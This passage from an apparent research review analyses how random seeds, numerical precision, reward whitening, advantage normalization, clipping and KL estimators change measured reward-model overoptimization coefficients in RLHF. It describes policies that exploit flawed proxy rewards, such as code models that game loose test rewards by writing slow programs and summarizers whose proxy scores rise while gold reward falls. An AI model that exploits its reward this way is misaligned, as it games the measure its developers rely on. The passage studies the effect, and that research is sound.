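| 7 million | 61.3 ± 1.4 | 59.0 ± 3.7 |
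| 44 million | 58.2 ± 1.0 | 63.0 ± 3.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 73.8 ± 0.8 | 63.1 ± 3.2 |

As with clean labels, PPO's spread is roughly three to four times that of best-of-n at every proxy size. The limited number of test prompts explains only part of the PPO spread. If Coste and colleagues used 1,000 prompts for PPO, as they did for best-of-n, chance in the evaluation would contribute a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, accounting for less than a quarter of the variance at each size. Making the proxy nearly 200 times larger, from 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, left the PPO spread about the same.

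### Large spreads in other language-model training

Other studies have repeated language-model training but measured accuracy or some aspect of behaviour rather than gold reward, so they provide only indirect evidence about α and β.

*Why2Speak* trains an 8-billion-parameter model to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. With three seeds per reward, it compares a reward for correct decisions with one that adds a bonus when the decision depends on the model's written reasoning. The outcome is a dependence gap, which measures how much more the first half of the model's reasoning moves its decisions towards those it makes with the full reasoning than filler text of the same length does.

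| Reward | Dependence gap | p-value within the run |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +0.046 | 0.020 |
| Correctness only | −0.070 | 0.0015 |
| Correctness only | +0.110 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| With reasoning bonus | +0.080 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| With reasoning bonus | +0.110 | 8.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| With reasoning bonus | +0.063 | 0.0013 |

Each run's result is statistically significant on its own, including those of two runs of the same recipe with opposite signs. Using these p-values to compare the rewards would be pseudoreplication. Treating each run as one observation gives average gaps of 0.029 and 0.084, which differ by about one standard error. Someone who trained only one model per reward could have concluded that the bonus raised the gap by 0.18 or lowered it by 0.047, depending on the seeds.

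This spread comes from a small-scale set-up. Training ran for 150 updates, each using 128 responses, and changed only a small set of added weights. More responses per update would average out some of the randomness.

Supervised fine-tuning can vary as much, even though it involves no sampling of responses during training. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and trained one configuration three times. The seed changed only the starting values of the added weights and the order of the data. The three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or recipe. They estimated that the variation from training was roughly twice the error from the limited number of questions, but with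 only three runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

Much of the low score came from how the second model answered. It left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. Its score on logic questions, where the possible answers are true, false and unknown, fell by about 20 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos traced a similar drop in one model to a shift from answering "true" to answering "unknown", while its accuracy on the other two kinds of question didn't change. A small change in how a model tends to answer can therefore change its accuracy score a lot.

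The three models differed little in other respects. All reasoned in Greek, and their median reasoning lengths were 132, 148 and 152 words. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers reduced the rate of missing answer lines from 24% to 2.5%. Missing answer lines may therefore cause less spread among policies trained that way.

### Small spreads in other language-model training

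Some reinforcement learning runs are much more consistent. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters to write programs for competitions. They trained a separate policy with each of six rewards, some of which they deliberately made easy to exploit. The strictest reward required a program to pass every test, while looser ones left out tests with large inputs, so a correct but slow program could earn full reward. They then evaluated every policy on the full set of tests.

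As the reward got looser, the policies exploited it on hard problems by writing more programs that ran out of time or memory and fewer that gave wrong answers. The share of problems solved stayed nearly the same. This trade-off persisted when Zheng and colleagues used other seeds, at both model sizes. It also appeared when the model could run code while reasoning and when it worked in a full terminal. Large random differences between runs would probably have changed the order of the six rewards in at least some of these settings.

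Zheng and colleagues also averaged the weights of two policies, one trained with a loose reward and one with a strict reward. As they varied the proportions, the averaged models moved smoothly from slow programs towards wrong answers, and their solve rates stayed nearly level. Policies that had drifted into very different solutions would not usually average so well, so the runs seem to have stayed in a region around their shared starting point where small changes in the weights cause small changes in behaviour.

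This shows that a policy can exploit a flawed reward in much the same way every time. But the flaw was simple and the same for every policy trained with a given reward. A learned proxy has many flaws, some of which depend on the seed used to train it, and the responses a policy happens to sample may affect which flaws it finds.

The steady results in *WinDOM*, *Bringing Value Models Back* and the three repeated runs by Khatri and colleagues are, like the solve rates here, measurements of the reward that training optimizes or something close to it.

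### Why a fixed seed may not fix a run

Reusing a seed reproduces the random numbers, but the arithmetic can still differ because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Huang and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both trained with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Just above 256, it can represent only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, because each sum rounds back down, but adding the two ones first gives 258. GPUs often keep more digits during a sum and round the result afterwards, which makes such errors smaller but doesn't remove them.

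The order of additions can change with the hardware, the software version, the number of responses in a batch or how the code pads them to equal length. For example, Huang and colleagues found that padding prompts on the left instead of the right changed the average score from a 6.9B reward model by 0.0005, which they describe as generally negligible.

A rounding difference too small to matter for a score can still change which token the policy samples. One PPO batch in their set-up has 512 summaries of up to 53 tokens, or up to about 27,000 choices. If rounding moved one ten-thousandth of the probability from one token to another at each choice, about three tokens in the first batch would differ, even with identical random numbers. Each changed token alters the rest of its summary, that summary's score and the next update to the policy. Nagarajan and colleagues found this kind of cascade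 in Atari games.

Large-scale training adds randomness that no seed controls. Zheng and colleagues keep all their GPUs busy by having some generate responses while others update the policy. The generating GPUs receive new weights only every few updates, so generation time and machine load affect which version of the policy generates a response and which batch the response joins. Their rewards also depend on time limits, so the same program may pass in one run and fail in another if it finishes close to its limit.

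Two runs with the same seed can therefore end up as different policies, so someone trying to reproduce a published β shouldn't expect an exact match just because the paper lists its seeds. But these runs aren't independent replicates, because they share their starting weights and usually most of their data order. The spread between them will tend to understate the variation between seeds, so a developer who wants to know how much β varies should change the seed.

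### What makes the spread larger or smaller?

The evidence that smaller models are more sensitive to the seed is weak. Both bad policies in Huang and colleagues' experiment were at the smallest size, as were the least accurate reward models. But the 7.7-point range in the Greek study came from a model with 36 billion parameters, about 4 billion of which are active for any one token. Kirouane and Petrocheilos leave open whether this kind of model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, is more sensitive to the seed than others.

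A stronger KL penalty should bring runs closer together. In the simple model above, doubling λ halves the distance every run travels. This halves the gap in d between a run with a steep proxy and one with a shallow proxy, but the ratio of their distances stays the same. Coste and colleagues found that a small penalty of 0.01 slightly reduced the disagreement among proxies at the end of training. To eliminate overoptimization against a single proxy with noisy labels, they needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered gold reward considerably. A strong penalty also shortens the range of d, which makes each estimate of β less precise.

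Zheng and colleagues got consistent results without a KL penalty, so how far a policy moves may matter more than the penalty itself. Their learning rate was about a twentieth of Huang and colleagues', for a similar number of updates. Both groups used optimizers from the Adam family, whose step size depends mainly on the learning rate. Allowing for the reduction in Huang and colleagues' learning rate during training, the weights in Zheng and colleagues' code experiments could move only about a tenth as far. This comparison is crude because the models and tasks differ, and a distance in weights doesn't convert into a KL divergence. But it fits with the growing disagreement among Coste and colleagues' proxies as training continued. Experiments that measure α and β have to go past the peak in gold reward, where differences between seeds are likely to be largest.

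The choice of metric can hide differences between policies or exaggerate them. When Zheng and colleagues varied the mix of two policies' weights, the average solve rate on hard problems stayed nearly level, but 47% of the problems were solved at some mixes and not at others. Some of that variation is chance, since they drew only ten programs per problem, but the models at opposite ends shared only about 55% of their solved problems. Win rates, by contrast, can exaggerate differences. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 preferred their policies' summaries more often when they were longer, so a seed that changes summary length may also change the win rate.

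Runs also seem to differ less on a quantity when training rewards it. In *Why2Speak*, the dependence gap had a standard deviation of 0.024 between seeds when the reward included a bonus for a closely related quantity, and 0.091 when it didn't. With three runs each, that difference could easily be chance, but the Greek models showed a similar pattern. They all reasoned in the same language, which every training example demonstrated, but differed in whether they added an answer line. Reinforcement learning pushes every run towards a higher training reward, which tends to bring their rewards together, but nothing pushes the runs towards the same value of anything else.

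The code experiments are a partial exception, because the number of slow programs was consistent even under rewards that ignored speed. However, gold reward is deliberately left out of training. If it behaves like the other unrewarded quantities, a small spread in accuracy or training reward is weak evidence that α and β are stable. The two bad 1B policies are an extreme case, because they had a higher training reward than the others but produced summaries that almost nobody would want.

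## How much do reward whitening, advantage normalization, clipping and learning rate change the result?

An ablation measures the effect of one implementation detail by training a policy with and without it. In RLHF, the measured effects range from no visible change to more than doubling a test score. Most of the ablations below report final scores or training curves, and none includes fits of α and β. They show whether a detail changes the policy, but showing that it changes the coefficients would require gold rewards at matched values of d.

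### Reward whitening

In PPO for language models, every token has its own reward. The last token gets the proxy's score, and each token also gets its share of the KL penalty. Reward whitening rescales all the token rewards in a minibatch by their standard deviation σ. In OpenAI's original 2019 RLHF code, which Huang and colleagues reproduced before their work on summaries, the whitening function subtracts the mean reward μ, divides by σ and adds the mean back. A token reward r therefore becomes

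$$\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma} + \mu = \frac{r}{\sigma} + \mu\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right).$$

The first term only changes the scale. The second is a constant that every token receives whatever its own reward, so the total for a response now depends on how many tokens it has. (What follows is a derivation from the code, not a measurement.)

A 53-token summary with a score of 4.5 on the last token and zero elsewhere has a mean reward of 0.085 and a standard deviation of 0.61, so the constant that whitening adds is about −0.054 per token. The last token's reward rises to 7.3, and each of the others falls from zero to −0.054. If the whole minibatch looks like this, a summary that earns the same score with ten fewer tokens gets 0.54 more whitened reward, equivalent to 0.33 points of proxy score on the original scale. Whitening therefore gives the policy an incentive to write shorter summaries even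 when doing so doesn't raise the proxy score.

The incentive reverses when the average score is negative. A score of −3.4 on the last token gives a constant of +0.075, which rewards length. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the initial policy's summary scores −3.4 and the PPO policy's scores 2.9, so a single run could start by rewarding length and end by penalizing it.

Both cases assume that the code doesn't add the constant to the padding after a summary ends. If it does, every response receives the constant the same number of times and the incentive disappears. The 2019 code always generated responses of a fixed length, so the constant was probably harmless there.

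Huang and colleagues trained summarization policies with and without reward whitening. The policies trained with whitening produced shorter summaries and won fewer comparisons against human-written ones. The paper plots this gap but doesn't give its size. Among summaries of similar length, the two kinds of policy did about equally well, so length seems to explain most of the gap. The direction of the effect fits the derivation for positive scores, but the experiment didn't test the mechanism. It also didn't establish whether the longer summaries were better or GPT-3.5, the judge, was biased toward length.

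A change in response length can affect both axes of the gold-reward curve. The KL divergence of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a policy that drifts equally far on each token but produces shorter responses has a smaller d. If the gold model gives longer responses higher scores, the gold reward also falls. Either effect could change the fitted coefficients.

Some differences in whitening code have little effect. TensorFlow's variance function divides by n, while PyTorch's divides by n − 1 by default. This changes the variance from 0.067 to 0.075 for the nine values in an example by Huang and colleagues, but it changes the standard deviation by only about 0.002% for the about 27,000 tokens in a real summarization batch.

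### Reward scaling and reward clipping

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) tests many of these details on a 7-billion-parameter policy trained to be helpful and harmless. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation made no clear difference to the training curves, although it had helped in training simulated robots. This may be because the Adam optimizer divides each gradient by a running average of the gradient's size, so multiplying every reward by the same number barely changes the updates. Gao and colleagues relied on this property when they rescaled their proxies after training, though they allowed for slight differences from algorithmic details.

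Scaling matters when the code rescales the proxy's score before subtracting the KL penalty. Dividing scores by 1.9, about the spread of Huang and colleagues' largest reward models, makes the penalty 1.9 times as strong relative to the score. In the simple model of the previous section, the policy then stops at a d 1.9 times smaller and a KL 3.6 times smaller. The gold-reward curve should therefore end at a lower KL but keep the same shape. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, gold reward depended only on the KL reached, whatever the penalty, so a stronger penalty acted like stopping early. They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

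Reward clipping limits the normalized reward to between −δ and δ. When two responses both exceed the upper limit, the policy gains nothing by preferring the higher-scoring one. Overoptimization depends on unusually high proxy scores, so a tight limit might reduce β. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* reports that runs with different limits looked alike early on. Later, the runs with looser limits moved further from the initial policy and reached higher proxy rewards, which didn't imply better human ratings. Even with δ = 0.3, the warning signs kept rising, and the paper predicts that such runs will also collapse if training continues. Clipping therefore seems to delay collapse rather than prevent it, but nobody compared the runs' quality at equal KL.

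### Advantage normalization

PPO code usually also normalizes advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation over a whole batch or minibatch. This divides the advantages for every prompt by the same number, so the prompts keep their relative weights.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training models to reason, does this separately for each prompt. Without using a value function, it samples a group of responses to the prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticizes the division because it gives extra weight to prompts on which the rewards hardly vary. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the policy answers a prompt correctly in a share p of attempts. The standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which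 is 0.50 at p = 0.5 and 0.22 at p = 0.95. The division therefore multiplies the weight of the easier prompt, relative to the harder one, by 2.3.

This changes the training objective. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) credits earlier work with showing that, for large groups and ignoring clipping, GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √p instead of p. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which equals the extra weight.

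With a learned proxy, dividing by the group's spread could also magnify errors. If proxy scores differ by 0.1 among the responses to one prompt and by 2 among the responses to another, both groups have the same spread after the division. The difference of 0.1 may be mostly noise in the proxy, but the policy learns from it as strongly as from the difference of 2. This might raise β, though that is only an inference.

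Advantage normalization had a related effect in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025), where longer correct answers received slightly less reward. If every answer to a prompt is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − w and 1, the shortest answer has a normalized advantage of (w/2)/(w/√12) = √3. The penalty size w cancels out, so a tiny penalty affects the advantage as much as a large one. With normalization, response length fell rapidly and accuracy fell with it.

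*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also criticizes how GRPO handles response length. GRPO averages its loss over the tokens of each response, so a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 contributes −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. Correct answers are likewise reinforced more per token when they are short. The paper found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations it checked, although PPO's published formula doesn't include it. Dr. GRPO, the corrected version it proposes, removes both divisions. On mathematics problems, this made wrong answers much shorter while preserving accuracy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends the fix when responses keep getting longer without getting more accurate.

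The largest measured effect of normalization comes from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), which added one technique at a time to PPO. For dialogue, the table gives the average score from a reward model not used in training, much like a gold reward. For programming, it gives the percentage of problems where at least one of five programs passed the tests.

| Version | Dialogue, reward | Introductory programming | Interview level | Competition level |
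|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

Without normalization, PPO made the programming model worse than before training. On dialogue, normalization added only 0.010 to a gain of 0.174. The table gives no confidence intervals, but the programming gap is probably too large to be due to random seeds, while the 0.010 on dialogue could easily be noise. Similar final scores also don't imply similar coefficients, because different pairs of α and β can give nearly the same curve.

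The moving reference model in the last row also affects the horizontal axis. It slowly follows the policy, so that run's KL penalty no longer measures distance from the initial policy and is the wrong quantity to use for d.

The choice between batch and group normalization seems to matter less. *Magistral* (2025) compares minibatch normalization, group normalization and no normalization, and reports no significant difference in test performance or in how fast responses lengthened. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* also finds that all three options performed similarly, with whole-batch scaling marginally ahead, but *GPG* (2025) reports that group scaling beat batch scaling on mathematics.

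These three studies rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. A reward that checks answers has few errors for normalization to magnify. The null results are therefore reassuring for that kind of training, but they are much weaker evidence about training with a learned reward model.

### Ratio clipping and value clipping

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* found that changing PPO's ratio-clipping range had little effect, and that clipping did not stabilize training the way a KL penalty did. This agrees with Ahmadian and colleagues, whose PPO runs rarely reached the clipping limits.

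Clipping matters more when the responses come from an older policy, because the ratios between the current and older policies' token probabilities can then move further from 1. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* let the policy get up to eight updates ahead of the one that generated the responses. It compared a loss that clips each token's ratio with two alternatives, one that computes a single ratio for the whole response and one that caps the ratio's influence but still learns from every token. Both alternatives settled at a substantially higher success rate than token clipping, so the choice of loss affected the final success rate as well as the speed of learning.

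In the same experiments, numerical precision also affected the result, though few people would think of it as part of the algorithm. Separate programs generated the responses and computed the updates, and rounding made their token probabilities differ slightly. These differences directly affect the ratio. Using 32-bit precision in the model's final layer raised the fitted ceiling on the success rate from 0.52 to 0.61.

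Value clipping affects the policy only through the advantages, and its effect depends on which other implementation details are used. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* reports that constraints on advantages and constraints on values conflicted when combined. Training converged with reward scaling and value clipping, and it also converged without value clipping when rewards and advantages were normalized and clipped. Testing one detail at a time against a fixed baseline can miss such interactions.

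That paper found no distinguishable effect from different gradient-clipping thresholds. Starting the value function from the reward model or from the fine-tuned language model gave similar results. But a bonus that encourages varied output was so sensitive that changing its own clipping threshold by 10% made training fail.

### Learning rate, batch size and the optimizer

With Adam, the learning rate largely sets the size of each step. If the updates keep pointing the same way, doubling the learning rate doubles d after a given number of updates and quadruples the KL. If the policy still follows the same path, it reaches each point in half as many updates, and α and β don't change.

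Real updates also contain noise, which pushes the policy in directions that have nothing to do with the reward. Gao and colleagues note that such movements can raise KL without raising either the proxy or the gold reward. Steady movement adds up, while random movement partly cancels, so its contribution to KL grows only in proportion to the number of updates. If u is the distance the policy has moved in useful directions, a simple model is

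$$d^2 = u^2 + ku.$$

The constant k grows with the learning rate, because larger steps add more noise for the same progress, and shrinks as the batch grows, because averaging over more responses reduces the noise. In this model, a higher learning rate moves the curve because the policy has made less useful progress by the time it reaches a given d.

Even a little noise of this kind can distort the fitted coefficients. Suppose gold reward follows the usual invented curve in u, with α = 1.0 and β = 0.30, and k = 1. Fitting the policy's gold rewards, measured without error at d = 1, 2, ..., 10, gives α = 0.88 and β = 0.245. The true peak moves only from 106 to 117 nats, but the fitted coefficients put it at 177. A developer would take the smaller β to mean that the proxy is more robust, although the proxy hasn't changed.

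No ablation here includes a plot of gold reward against KL at several learning rates, so we don't know how large k is in real RLHF. The nearest evidence that different ways of reaching the same KL give the same gold reward comes from Gao and colleagues' penalty experiments. But they found that best-of-n and PPO have very different gold rewards at equal KL, so the method can matter. They also reported that PPO's built-in restraint on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, but they didn't know why.

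The results on batch size are mixed. Larger batches added four points on introductory programming problems in the table above and nothing on dialogue. In *Magistral*, batch size itself had little effect, but splitting each batch into more than two minibatches reduced performance. More minibatches mean more updates from the same responses, so the policy drifts further from the version that generated them. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* lists batch size among the choices that change the level of performance a policy eventually reaches.

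A reported learning rate doesn't fully determine how fast the policy changes. Adam adds a small constant, ε, to the denominator of its update. PyTorch and TensorFlow apply ε at different points in the calculation, so early in training PyTorch's ε is effectively much smaller and its updates are larger. Huang and colleagues gave both libraries the same recorded responses, rewards and settings. The table gives the results after two passes through that batch.

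| Optimizer | Approximate KL from the starting policy | Tokens clipped |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow's Adam | 0.00037 | 0.46% |
| PyTorch's Adam | 0.00237 | 2.0% |
| PyTorch, rewritten to match TensorFlow | 0.00037 | 0.52% |

Changing only the library made KL about six times as large. Over full training runs, the two versions performed similarly with the small GPT-2 model, but with the larger GPT-2 XL, the PyTorch version produced sharp spikes in both KL and proxy score. One seed reached a KL of 17.5 nats, although the code adjusted the KL penalty to target 6. The authors suspected overoptimization. It is unclear from these runs whether the PyTorch policies followed a different gold-reward curve or just went further along the same one.

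### How the measurement of KL changes α and β

The coefficients can also change with the choice of KL estimator, even when the policy stays the same. For PPO, computing the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible response, so researchers estimate it from samples. For each sampled token, let ℓ be its log-probability under the trained policy minus its log-probability under the initial policy. One estimator is ℓ itself, and another is ℓ²/2, which Coste and colleagues used. A third common estimator, the corrected log-ratio ℓ + e^(−ℓ) − 1, is never negative. Its average is also correct, because e^(−ℓ) averages exactly 1 over samples from the trained policy.

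A small model shows how the three estimators compare. Suppose a response has 50 tokens and the log-ratios are independent and normally distributed, with equal KL on every token. Summing each estimator over the tokens gives these averages, with the standard deviation between responses after the ±:

| True KL (nats) | Log-ratio | Half the square | Corrected log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 ± 0.45 | 0.1 ± 0.02 | 0.1 ± 0.02 |
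| 10 | 10 ± 4.5 | 11 ± 2.2 | 10 ± 2.1 |
| 100 | 100 ± 14 | 200 ± 35 | 100 ± 50 |

Near the initial policy, the plain log-ratio is by far the noisiest estimator: even with 1,000 responses, its standard error at 0.1 nats is 14% of the true value. At 100 nats it is the most precise of the three estimators, while half the square gives twice the true KL. Real log-ratios have more extreme values than a normal distribution, which would make the exponential in the corrected version even noisier. Distances this large are realistic for such short responses, since one of Huang and colleagues' summarization policies reached about 85 nats.

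If the measured KL is always c times the true one, the effect on the coefficients follows from substitution. The measured distance is √c times d, and rewriting the reinforcement learning formula in terms of it gives

$$\beta' = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{c}}, \qquad \alpha' = \frac{\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\log c}{\sqrt{c}}.$$

The predicted peak KL becomes c times as large, and the gold reward at the peak stays the same. One set of policies, with true values α = 1.0 and β = 0.30, could therefore appear in papers as any of these:

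| How KL is measured | c | α | β | Peak KL as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly, in nats | 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 106 |
| In bits | 1.44 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 153 |
| At twice the true value | 2 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 213 |
| As an average per token, 53 tokens | 1/53 | 2.94 | 2.18 | 2.0 |

Within one study, a constant c scales every β equally and doesn't change their order. With different studies, it makes the β values incomparable unless both groups report how they measured KL. Half the squared log-ratio is worse because its c isn't constant, rising from 1.1 at 10 nats to 2 at 100 nats in the example above. This changes the shape of the curve, so no single correction can fix the coefficients.

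It is easy to compute d from the wrong KL. The PPO code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) records "approx_kl", a per-token average that compares the policy with the one that generated the current batch, not with the initial policy, so its square root is not d. Sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are, can also cause errors. If the code samples at one temperature and computes probabilities at another, the log-ratios describe a different policy from the one that generated the responses. Huang and colleagues found informally that failing to adjust the probabilities for temperature made KL rise faster than expected and performance deteriorate.

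Multiplying every gold score by 1.9 multiplies α and β by 1.9 but does not change their ratio or the predicted location of the peak. Two papers can therefore report the same peak location for a proxy but values of β that differ by a factor of two. An error in the zero point does move the peak, because the fitted formula has no intercept to absorb it. If the estimate of the initial policy's average gold score is 0.1 too low, every later point is 0.1 too high. With measurements at d = 1, 2, ..., 10, this error raises the fitted β from 0.30 to 0.32 and lowers the predicted peak from 106 to 98 nats.

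### Why more seeds don't remove a difference in code

Averaging over seeds cancels random movements in β, but a difference in code shifts all the runs together. If a codebase shifts the average β by b from the value someone wants to know, the expected squared error of an average over k runs is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{k}.$$

If the shift and the standard deviation between runs are both 0.03, the typical error is 0.042 with one run, 0.035 with three and 0.030 with a hundred. The 95% interval from a hundred runs would be only about ±0.006, but its centre would be about 0.03 away from the correct value.

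*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that changing the number format moved the fitted performance ceiling, which is a different constant from the overoptimization coefficients, by 0.09. That is more than four times the paper's 0.02 margin for differences between repeated runs. Repeating only the low-precision run would have kept giving a ceiling of about 0.52, without revealing the effect of the number format.

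The shift b is a bias if β is meant to describe the proxy or PPO in general, but it is part of the answer for someone who only wants to know how their own code behaves. PPO for language models has no standard version. *OpenRLHF* (2024) normalizes both rewards and advantages, and computes the advantage statistics across all machines. *VinePPO* (2024) normalizes advantages but leaves its rewards as 0 or 1. Averaging over such choices requires training with several implementations.

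Comparing two proxies with the same code removes only the part of the shift that affects both equally. If reward whitening favours short responses, it counteracts the errors of a proxy that overvalues length and adds to the errors of one that overvalues brevity. The first proxy could then have the smaller β with whitening and the larger β without it, no matter how many seeds each comparison used.

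## Which conclusions drawn from the coefficients survive the noise?

A difference in β between two reward models counts as evidence only if it exceeds the ordinary variation between runs. If β has a standard deviation of σ_b between runs, two runs of the same recipe differ by more than 2.8σ_b only 5% of the time. None of the studies behind the published coefficients measured σ_b, so the calculations below keep the invented example with α = 1.0, β = 0.30 and a spread of 10% (σ_b = 0.03). With that spread, the β values of two single runs would have to differ by about 28% to count as evidence.

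### Gold reward rises and then falls

The conclusion that true reward declines is safe because it needs little precision. A decline can be seen by comparing checkpoints within one run, so differences between runs don't matter. For the decline to be typical of a recipe, β has to be positive in most runs. With an average β of 0.30, even a spread of 50% of that average would leave β positive in about 98% of runs.

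The pattern also appears in other set-ups. Gao and colleagues saw similar-looking curves when they trained models to answer questions using a web browser. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports the pattern for a second model family and a second dataset. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, which mostly uses eight seeds per method, the average gold reward after one round of training fell below zero once KL passed about 200 nats.

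Not every run declines, though. Coste and colleagues write only that performance "often begins to regress", and one of their five otherwise identical 44-million-parameter proxies didn't overoptimize. The largest policies trained with IPO, a relative of direct preference optimization, showed little or no overoptimization. Some of these runs may have stopped before their peak.

### Larger reward models have smaller β

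Gao and colleagues report that β falls smoothly as the proxy grows from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, roughly linearly with the logarithm of its size. For PPO, they apparently trained one policy per proxy size, which seems too few to support a scaling law.

A good defence of this design is that it can estimate σ_b without repeated runs. Each size has its own proxy and its own policy run, so if the true β changes smoothly with size, the scatter of the points around a smooth line is an estimate of σ_b. With seven sizes and a straight line, the 95% interval for σ_b runs from 0.62 to 2.5 times the estimate. Three seeds at a single size give a wider interval, from 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate.

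The trend can also be much more certain than any one point. Suppose β falls from 0.40 to 0.20 over seven sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and σ_b is 0.03. The fitted fall then has a standard error of 0.034, so it is nearly six standard errors from zero. But β differs by only 0.033 between neighbouring sizes, so with one run per size, a given pair of neighbours would come out in the wrong order 22% of the time. Across the six pairs, you would expect at least one reversal. If a real trend this steep showed no reversals, that would suggest σ_b is smaller than 0.03.

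We can't use this to calculate σ_b for the 2022 experiments, because Gao and colleagues plot the coefficients without listing their values, and the text gives neither the number of sizes nor a measure of the scatter. It describes the PPO trend only as clean.

Other experiments support the direction of the effect. In the eight-seed experiments on repeated rounds of RLHF, 160-million-parameter proxies consistently led to higher gold reward than 70-million-parameter ones. Raychev and colleagues do publish a measure of scatter. In their regression, the top-five ratings of the separately trained policies typically miss the fitted values by about 51 Elo points. For judges that answer immediately, the fitted gain from the smallest judge (0.6 billion parameters) to the largest (14 billion) is about 620 points, far larger than the scatter. But among the judges that reason first, the 8-billion-parameter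 judge beat the 14-billion-parameter one by 56 points in peak rating, a gap that could easily be noise.

The conclusion therefore holds for reward models that differ greatly in size, but it is much less secure for models of similar size. None of the supporting experiments includes fitted values of β.

### How much a smooth trend can hide

The scatter around a trend reflects only what varies from point to point, so anything that shifts every β by the same amount moves the whole line and leaves the scatter unchanged. In the 2022 experiments, all the proxies learned from one gold model's labels, and all the policies in the size comparison had 1.2 billion parameters. They probably also shared an initial policy and a codebase. The paper doesn't report whether the runs shared a prompt order.

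Suppose half the variance in β comes from such shared causes. The σ_b estimated from the scatter would then be 0.021 instead of the true 0.03, and the whole line could be off by another 0.021 no matter how many sizes it covered. At β = 0.30, an error of 0.021 changes the predicted peak KL by a factor of about 1.6. The shared error matters less for ranking the proxies, because it shifts every β together.

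A trend can look clean when its points share most of their randomness, and the experiments by Aouad and colleagues may be an example. With their smallest proxies and noise-free labels, an R² of 0.992 means the peak gold rewards typically differ from the fitted line by no more than about 3% of the total rise. But those proxies may all be checkpoints of one training run, so the 3% may not reflect how much retraining the proxies would move the peaks.

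With noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noise-free ones, the same calculation gives a scatter of about 8%. Aouad and colleagues kept the starting weights, data order and evaluation responses the same, so the labels caused the increase. The noisy labels may have moved individual points at random, or they may have changed the shape of the trend so that the line fits less well. Aouad and colleagues suspect that the shape changed, because their theory predicts that the trend takes more comparisons to appear when labels are noisy. Scatter can't distinguish these explanations. This is a general problem for the defence, because scatter around the line measures noise correctly only if the line has the right shape.

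Gao and colleagues also excluded two very small proxy reward models, partly because they were off the trend. This could have made the trend look cleaner. Points off the trend are evidence of scatter, so removing them weakens any argument based on how little scatter remains.

Holding α constant across the PPO fits matters more, because β then also absorbs variation in the early gain and mostly measures how high a curve lies over the measured range. A smooth trend in this β is good evidence that larger proxies gave consistently higher curves. It is weaker evidence that the rate of decline or the predicted peak changed regularly with proxy size.

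### α is nearly independent of reward-model size

This claim depends largely on the same modelling choice. Gao and colleagues also report no error bars, and a finding of no effect needs tight ones, because a wide interval around zero is also compatible with a sizeable effect.

An invented example shows how a trend in α could go unnoticed. Suppose α rises from 0.95 to 1.05 between the smallest and the largest proxy, while β stays at 0.30. If an analyst fixes α at 1.0 and measures gold reward at d = 1, 2, ..., 10, the fitted β falls from 0.324 to 0.276. A 10% rise in α would look like a 15% fall in β. Some of the published fall in β could have this cause, though a fall much larger than 15% would require a larger trend in α.

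Gao and colleagues estimated both constants for best-of-n, and there α did change with proxy size, so it would be unwise to treat a constant α as a general property of reward models. It is a reasonable simplification for comparing one set of PPO curves, but the evidence doesn't establish that α is constant.

### Policy size hardly affects overoptimization

Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model and, separately, against a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training. But both policies reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for both.

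Two policy sizes can't reveal a trend, and Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation. The close match is still informative about noise. If β varied by 10% between runs with α constant, the peaks of two independent runs would typically differ in KL by a factor of about two and a half, even if policy size had no effect. Either the authors were lucky, or the peaks in their set-up varied less than the invented example assumes. (Shared seeds could also have kept the runs close together.)

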